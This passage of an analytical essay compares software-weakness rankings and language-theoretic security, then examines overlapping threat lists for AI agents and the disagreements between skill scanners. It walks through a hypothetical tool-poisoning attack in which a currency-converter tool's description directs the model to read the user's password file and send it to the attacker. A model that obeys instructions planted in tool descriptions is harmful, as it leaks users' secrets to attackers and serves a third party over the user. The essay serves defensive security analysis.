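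Counts vary far more than severity scores. In the 2019 data, cross-site scripting had 1,571 records with an average severity of 5.83, while SQL injection had 384 with an average of 8.89. Cross-site scripting was about four times as frequent, and SQL injection was only about one and a half times as severe, so cross-site scripting scores much higher when count and severity are multiplied.

Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the count twice. This turns 1,571 into 2.00 and 384 into 1.78, so cross-site scripting's advantage in frequency shrinks to 12% and severity determines the order. They also made separate lists for broad and specific weaknesses. On their list of 20 specific weaknesses, SQL injection came first and cross-site scripting no longer appeared. Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues repeated the criticism using ten years of data in *A Decade of Reoccurring Software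 Weaknesses* (2021).

In 2022, MITRE tried a version of the new formula and wrote that the critique "seems to apply" to that year's list too. Cross-site scripting ranked second, although it had the lowest average severity of any weakness on the list or ranked just outside it. MITRE expected to make major changes the following year. It has since changed how it counts records, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) still multiplies frequency by severity in the same way.

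The old formula multiplies the number of flaws by their average score to get a total, which is a sensible measure if a flaw scored 9 does one and a half times as much harm as one scored 6. But the scale stops at 10, and losing a whole customer database may be hundreds of times worse than having a page defaced. Double logarithms correct for this rather crudely, and Galhardo and colleagues admit that there is no true answer to check either formula against.

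One alternative is to look at what attackers use, which Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, consider useful for guiding code review. MITRE publishes a second ranking based only on vulnerabilities that CISA knows attackers have exploited. It still uses the usual formula, but the result is very different:

| Weakness | Place on the 2025 Top 25 | Place among exploited vulnerabilities |
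| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Not in the top ten |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 1 |

A company that budgeted by the Top 25 might spend first on cross-site scripting, while one that used the ranking of exploited vulnerabilities might start with command injection and memory errors. The second ranking is based on only 182 records, and MITRE warns that a single record can change the order below tenth place. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* adds that some kinds of attack are much harder to detect than others. Neither ranking can establish that a weakness has become less common, but together they give a company a better idea of what to fix than either does alone.

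### One cause behind many input flaws

SQL injection and cross-site scripting are much the same mistake in different languages. In both, a program passes untrusted text to an interpreter, which treats part of it as a command. MITRE sorted its 15 stubborn weaknesses into informal groups and put seven, including these two, under error-prone processing of untrusted data.

Some researchers think this reaches well beyond injection. Their approach, *language-theoretic security* or LangSec, treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe how this could improve input checking and software design in general. LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security* attributes the insecurity of the internet to programmers handling input in an ad hoc way, with scattered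 checks. It says they should instead write down the rules for valid input and use a *recogniser*, a component that accepts only inputs that follow those rules. The rest of the program would act only on accepted input.

Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, trace input-handling bugs to two patterns:

- **Insufficient recognition:** The checks don't establish what the rest of the program assumes. Fingerd assumed that a name would fit into 512 characters but never checked. A recogniser with that limit would have rejected the attack.
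- **Parser differentials:** Two components interpret the same input differently. For instance, a filter may find no script in a comment, while a browser finds one and runs it.

The theory also gives a reason to keep input formats simple. For simple enough languages, a program can check whether two sets of rules accept exactly the same inputs. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this in every case for context-free grammars, which are more powerful and can describe structures nested to any depth. A designer who chooses a complicated format may therefore have no general way to check that two components agree on which inputs to accept.

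LangSec has produced practical tools, such as a kit for building parsers. *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) says Patterson also developed the first language-theoretic defence against SQL injection. But there seems to be no measurement of LangSec's effects to compare with Android's. The theory mostly explains why parameterised queries work. It doesn't seem to have led to them or to memory-safe languages, the main remedies, because both were in use long before 2011.

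Recognisers also don't prevent every weakness. A valid image could still trigger a use after free if the program mismanages its memory, and a recogniser can't remove a password that a programmer has left in the code. A recogniser written in C can also have overflows of its own. Parsers are therefore a good place to combine recognisers with memory-safe languages, and Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON with memory-safe versions.

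Seeing the shared cause helped a great deal with memory errors, because switching to a memory-safe language prevents most of them without anyone having to classify each bug. It helped less with injection. There it suggested a design that Google could use for both databases and web pages, in which dangerous functions don't accept ordinary text. Google's engineers still had to find those functions and write separate rules for each language, and the names of specific weaknesses were useful for that.

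## Does having many lists divide the work on agent security?

Separate names for SQL injection and cross-site scripting were useful because each weakness needed its own fix. In agent security, several names often refer to the same attack, because several groups publish lists at the same time. At best, people lose some time translating between lists. At worst, an attack gets through because teams and defences follow different lists and each team assumes that another team or defence will stop it.

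### At least ten lists

These are the main lists that someone securing an agent might reasonably consult:

| List | Date | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | 2023, third edition in 2026 | Risks that don't need an agent, such as misinformation |
| OWASP *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* | February 2025 | More detail than a top ten allows |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | December 2025 | Messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust |
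| OWASP MCP Top 10 | 2025 | Problems in the protocol that connects models to tools |
| OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 | 2026 | Problems in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for an agent |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2020, updated often | The steps attackers take, with real cases |
| NIST *Adversarial Machine Learning* | 2025 edition | Common terms for attacks on predictive and generative AI |
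| Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes | 2025 | Safety failures as well as security failures |
| ATFAA/SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services employees | 2025 | Nine threats paired with six defensive strategies |
| Cisco's AI security framework | December 2025 | Harmful content, and much finer detail on attacks |

Half of the lists come from OWASP, which has tended to add one whenever developers add a new layer of software. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 55 AI threats to see which ones insurers cover, reports that the skills list was still an incubator project in spring 2026. It also finds that several entries on the skills list overlap with threats it had already listed for MCP, because both concern untrustworthy components and poor isolation.

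Ten is a conservative count. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the scanners that check skills for security problems, reviewed threat classifications in 34 academic papers and 15 industry documents.

### One attack under four labels

Before an agent can use a tool, its software gives the model a description of what the tool does. With MCP, whoever runs the tool's server supplies this description. Suppose an attacker runs a currency converter and adds an instruction to its description, directing the model to first read the user's password file and include the contents in its request. The user sees a tool called "currency converter" and asks for a price in euros. The model follows the instruction and sends the passwords to the attacker.

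Four catalogues would probably label this attack as follows:

| Catalogue | Most likely label | Another reasonable label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic Top 10 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Goal hijack (ASI01) |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 edition | Prompt injection (LLM01) | Supply chain (LLM04) |
| Cisco | Tool poisoning, a form of tool exploitation | Goal manipulation through tools |
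| Leung and colleagues | Tool description injection | Indirect prompt injection |

OWASP's MCP list also uses "tool poisoning", so the vocabulary may be starting to settle. But different labels for the attack suggest different remedies. "Supply chain" suggests checking who published the tool and whether its description has changed, "prompt injection" suggests treating the description as untrusted text, and "tool exploitation" suggests limiting what the agent's tools can reach. All three remedies would help, but a team that looks up only one label may well find only one of them.

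### Scoring 16 frameworks

Reading several lists is worthwhile if each covers something the others miss. In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to measure this in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A framework scored 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. Its coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2.

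OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage score, 65.3%, ahead of a US Defense Department toolkit and ATFAA/SHIELD, which both got 62.2%. The OWASP score is for five documents together, so it doesn't measure the coverage of the Agentic Top 10 alone. Most of the score also comes from indirect guidance, and OWASP got a 3 on only 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%).

Nguyen and colleagues also claim in the abstract that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. This can't be right, because OWASP's overall figure of 65.3% is an average over the nine categories, weighted by size, so OWASP must cover at least that share of the threats in one of them. The data do support a weaker claim about all 16 frameworks together. Their average score is below 1.6 in every category, and Nguyen and colleagues treat 1.6 as the point where most frameworks offer meaningful help. But several of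 the 16 are general guidelines that contain little about agents, and one covers only 6.2% of the threats. Their low scores pull down the averages but don't make OWASP's guidance any worse.

The list of threats is a bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues gave a generative AI model detailed descriptions of agent systems and asked it to propose threats and explain why each differed from those facing a single AI system. That requirement probably biased it toward finding distinctions. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review. In describing the scoring, Nguyen and colleagues don't say who scored the frameworks or whether a second person agreed.

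Every threat also counts equally toward coverage. The final list has 34 items on non-determinism (agents behaving differently from one run to the next) and only seven on injection, so a framework that fully addressed injection would gain less than four percentage points. At least one framework helped with all but five items, and one of those five is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks".

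So 65.3% is a poor measure of how much of the real danger OWASP covers. The differences between frameworks are more informative. OWASP scored best on identity and memory poisoning, ATLAS on the exploitation of trust between agents, and the Defense Department toolkit on data leaks. Between them, the 16 frameworks scored at least 2 on 188 of the 193 threats, compared with about 126 for OWASP alone. If the scores are even roughly right, the frameworks complement each other a good deal. But few companies have time to read all 16.

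### Cisco's single framework

Cisco's solution is one large framework. Its first release had 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also included lists of 14 threats to MCP, 22 threats to the supply chain and 25 kinds of harmful content.

In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Cisco criticises the two OWASP lists for covering little of an AI system's life cycle and little harmful content, and for not detailing how attacks play out. The criticisms are accurate, but Cisco also acknowledges that OWASP limited the lists to ten risks on purpose. They are mostly reasons to use a second document, such as Cisco's own framework, alongside a top ten.

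A table in the same report rates the main frameworks on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, and no other framework gets more than one. Cisco chose the dimensions, which include "unified integration", its framework's main selling point. At least one rating is also debatable, since Cisco gives ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, while Nguyen and colleagues scored ATLAS highest of 16 frameworks on trust between agents. Neither assessment is conclusive, but Cisco's table alone isn't a sufficient basis for a buyer's decision.

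Cisco's framework also has some of the faults Cisco finds in others. Cisco criticizes the OWASP lists as hard to turn into controls, but the first release of its own framework doesn't fully map threats to controls either. Cisco planned to publish a separate taxonomy for agents later. Some of the framework's numbers also have two meanings within the report. AITech-1.3 means multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix. Such errors are easy to make with more than 170 numbered entries, and they would cause real trouble in an audit.

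A company that adopts Cisco's framework will still work with suppliers and auditors who use OWASP's, so it will need a way to translate between the two frameworks.

### What a crosswalk can lose

Crosswalks are the usual way to translate between lists. The 2025 LLM list linked to other frameworks under each entry. In the 2026 edition, OWASP replaced those links with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and gives the version used for each. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* calls this the most immediately useful structural change for people who have to fit AI risks into an existing compliance programme.

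Three of the nine frameworks are from OWASP: the Agentic Top 10, a guide to data security and a system for scoring vulnerabilities. The nine serve different purposes, from cataloguing mistakes to rating severity. Readers can follow a link from an entry in one framework to an entry in another, but the two entries aren't necessarily equivalent.

The difference matters when someone uses a crosswalk to convert records. In a survey of attacks on agents from March 2026, Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, maps seven routes of attack to the 2025 LLM list and to ATLAS, and describes the mappings as "conceptual rather than one-to-one". Six of the seven routes map to two OWASP categories, share a category with another route, or both:

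| Route of attack | 2025 LLM categories |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and content | Prompt injection |
| Document stores | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Tools | Improper output handling; excessive agency |
| Cloud services | Excessive agency; unbounded consumption |
| Memory | Prompt injection; data and model poisoning |
| Messages between agents | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
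| Supply chain | Supply chain |

If a company follows this table and files an attack on an agent's memory under prompt injection, an analyst who later tries to convert the record back can't tell from the label alone whether the attack came through a prompt, the memory or another agent. The company therefore has to keep the original description too.

Part of the problem is the choice of list. Dehghantanha notes that the LLM list has no dedicated category for memory or for communication between agents, but the Agentic Top 10 has one for each. Mapping to that list would preserve more of the distinctions, but its categories overlap, which would cause new ambiguities.

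Crosswalks between lists go out of date when a list is renumbered. Dehghantanha's table identifies the OWASP categories only by number, under a heading that gives the year. In August 2026, OWASP moved excessive agency from LLM06 to LLM03. Someone who looks up the table's entry for tools, "LLM05, LLM06", in the new edition will find data poisoning and unbounded consumption. Only the first two categories on the list kept their numbers, so most of the mapping is wrong for anyone who overlooks the year.

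OWASP could avoid this by giving each category a permanent identifier, as CWE does for weaknesses, and publishing the rank separately. Until then, an old mapping stays accurate for the old documents if it states their version, as the new appendix does. To keep the mapping current, someone still has to check up to 90 links between ten risks and nine frameworks.

### Do different labels hide the same finding?

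The best evidence that the vocabulary is fragmented comes from Gao and colleagues' November 2026 study of skill scanners. One marketplace listed more than 1.3 million skills that October, so people depend on automatic scanners, and each scanner has its own risk categories.

One skill in the study generates audio and sends it through a messaging service, passing an access token in a command. A scanner from Snyk reported a high-severity problem with credentials and recommended blocking the skill. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged missing user warnings but passed the skill. Two other scanners also passed it and reported no problem with credentials. A user who sees these four results can't easily tell whether the first two scanners found the same problem.

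To compare such reports, Gao and colleagues translated each scanner's categories into a common set of mechanisms, such as code execution or manipulation of instructions. They then counted each mechanism once per skill:

| Skills | Scanners | Mechanisms reported | Reported by only one scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 386 from public marketplaces | 4 | 773 | 79.9% |
| 317 known to be malicious | 3 | 828 | 82.4% |

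Some of this disagreement is only about names. In one malicious skill, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. Cisco's called it a supply chain attack, and the other, Caterpillar, called it data exfiltration. Even after translation, the two labels counted as different mechanisms, manipulating dependencies and executing code.

Different names can't explain most of the disagreement between the scanners SkillSpector and Snyk. At least one of them reported a recognisable mechanism for 206 marketplace skills, but for 147 of these the other reported none. For another 37, both reported mechanisms but had none in common. A shared vocabulary might have resolved some of those 37 cases, but the 147 seem mostly to reflect differences in what the scanners look for or notice. Gao and colleagues point out that their figures mix differences in naming with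 differences in detection. They didn't establish which of the marketplace findings were correct, so a scanner that reports more isn't necessarily better.

Of the 168 categories that Gao and colleagues examined, 59% don't specify what the attacker is trying to achieve. They recommend that scanner makers agree on a common way to record where an attack enters, how it works and what it aims at, while keeping the original report and evidence. The evidence seems especially useful, because anyone who sees the same command quoted in two alerts knows that they concern the same thing, even if the scanners give it different names.

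### Does anyone fall between two teams?

A more serious worry is that separate labels lead companies to assign each threat to a different team. In a large company, one team may approve software suppliers, another may filter malicious prompts, and a third may manage permissions. The currency converter could get past all of them because its publisher has a valid signature, the filter checks emails and web pages but not tool descriptions, and the agent needs to read files.

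This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. A case like this also wouldn't prove that the lists were to blame, because most large companies had separate teams for suppliers and permissions long before anyone published a list of threats to agents. A company could test for the effect by describing the attack to each team, first without a name and then with an OWASP category, and asking each time who is responsible for stopping it. If the answers change, the labels are affecting who takes responsibility.

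Insurance offers some indirect evidence. Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that the same AI loss can look like a cyberattack, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime, each with a different policy. How a loss is labelled can therefore decide who pays for it. For example, whether a cyber policy covers a prompt injection may depend on whether the attack counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. But the researchers coded what insurers say publicly rather than what insurers pay, and the different policies existed before the threat lists did.

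### Do researchers defend against one threat at a time?

Research also has gaps that could come from treating threats separately. InjecAgent covers only three of the 12 kinds of system in the registry of agent incidents. Dehghantanha graded the evidence in about 40 works and found that research on attacks through tools and document stores was mostly peer-reviewed, while the evidence for defences against threats to several agents, or across a system's life cycle, came mostly from preprints. Good shared tests for tool misuse were only beginning to appear.

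Testing one threat at a time can miss attacks that combine several. Dehghantanha describes an attacker who uses one tool to write a file that later manipulates the agent through another tool. Each step may look harmless by itself. In a similar case, an injected instruction spread through Peters-Gill and colleagues' team of agents.

None of this shows that the lists caused the gaps. Researchers may study injection through tools because it's important and fairly easy to test, and would probably do so without a list. They could check this by comparing whether research increased more on threats that got their own category than on similar threats that didn't. In the meantime, the more useful step is to test whole attacks as well as single categories. Dehghantanha notes that such tests often reveal faults in how components work together that narrower tests miss.

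### Why several lists may be better than one

People also have good reasons to group threats differently. Leung and colleagues found that threats that look alike to a security engineer can fall under different insurance policies, so they kept some overlapping entries separate. An engineer deciding where to put a filter might reasonably merge them. CWE already arranges the same weaknesses in several views to suit different uses.

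In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every set of categories makes some things easier to see and others harder. One of their examples is the international list of diseases, which statisticians, doctors and insurers use for different purposes. If they are right, a single official list of agent threats would suit some of its users and force the rest to work around it.

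People can also cooperate without agreeing on exactly what a shared term means. In 1989, Star and James Griesemer described how a natural history museum in Berkeley relied on scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators who wanted different things from it. The museum's director asked collectors to fill in a standard form with details about each animal, such as where they had caught it. A trapper could do this without knowing the director's theories of evolution. Star and Griesemer called things like these specimens and forms *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

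A software supplier, a bank and an insurer can all recognise EchoLeak as an example of "goal hijack", even if the supplier is thinking about filters, the bank about permissions and the insurer about lost data. That shared example is enough to start a useful conversation, which is much of what an awareness list is for.

A loosely defined label isn't enough for a contract, an insurance claim or a count of incidents, where the parties need to know exactly what the label includes. The museum used loose terms too, but its collectors recorded places and dates precisely, which made the specimens useful to people with different theories. The equivalent for agents would be a standard record of each incident with the text that reached the model, the action the agent took and the permissions it used. Groups could then keep their own categories and still compare cases.

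### Sorting the work by control

Organising the work around defences is another way to avoid arguments about labels. SHIELD, the defensive half of ATFAA/SHIELD, groups defences into six strategies: separating systems, monitoring behaviour, verifying integrity, limiting privilege escalation, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and distributing oversight.

For the currency converter, an engineer could confirm that the tool's description hasn't changed since someone reviewed it, block the tool's access to the password file, and require approval for any new access. These steps are the same whether the attack is classified as tool poisoning or a supply chain problem, and they give each team a concrete task that someone can check.

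General controls can be vague about particular threats. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, ATFAA/SHIELD offered at least indirect help with 120 of the 193 threats, but a direct and specific remedy for only six of them. Someone still has to check whether the controls would stop particular attacks, and threat lists are a convenient source of attacks to try.

A company can keep its own table of controls, each with an owner and a test, and add labels from OWASP, ATLAS or Cisco wherever a customer or auditor needs them. When OWASP next renumbers a list, the company would have to update the labels but could keep the same owners and tests.
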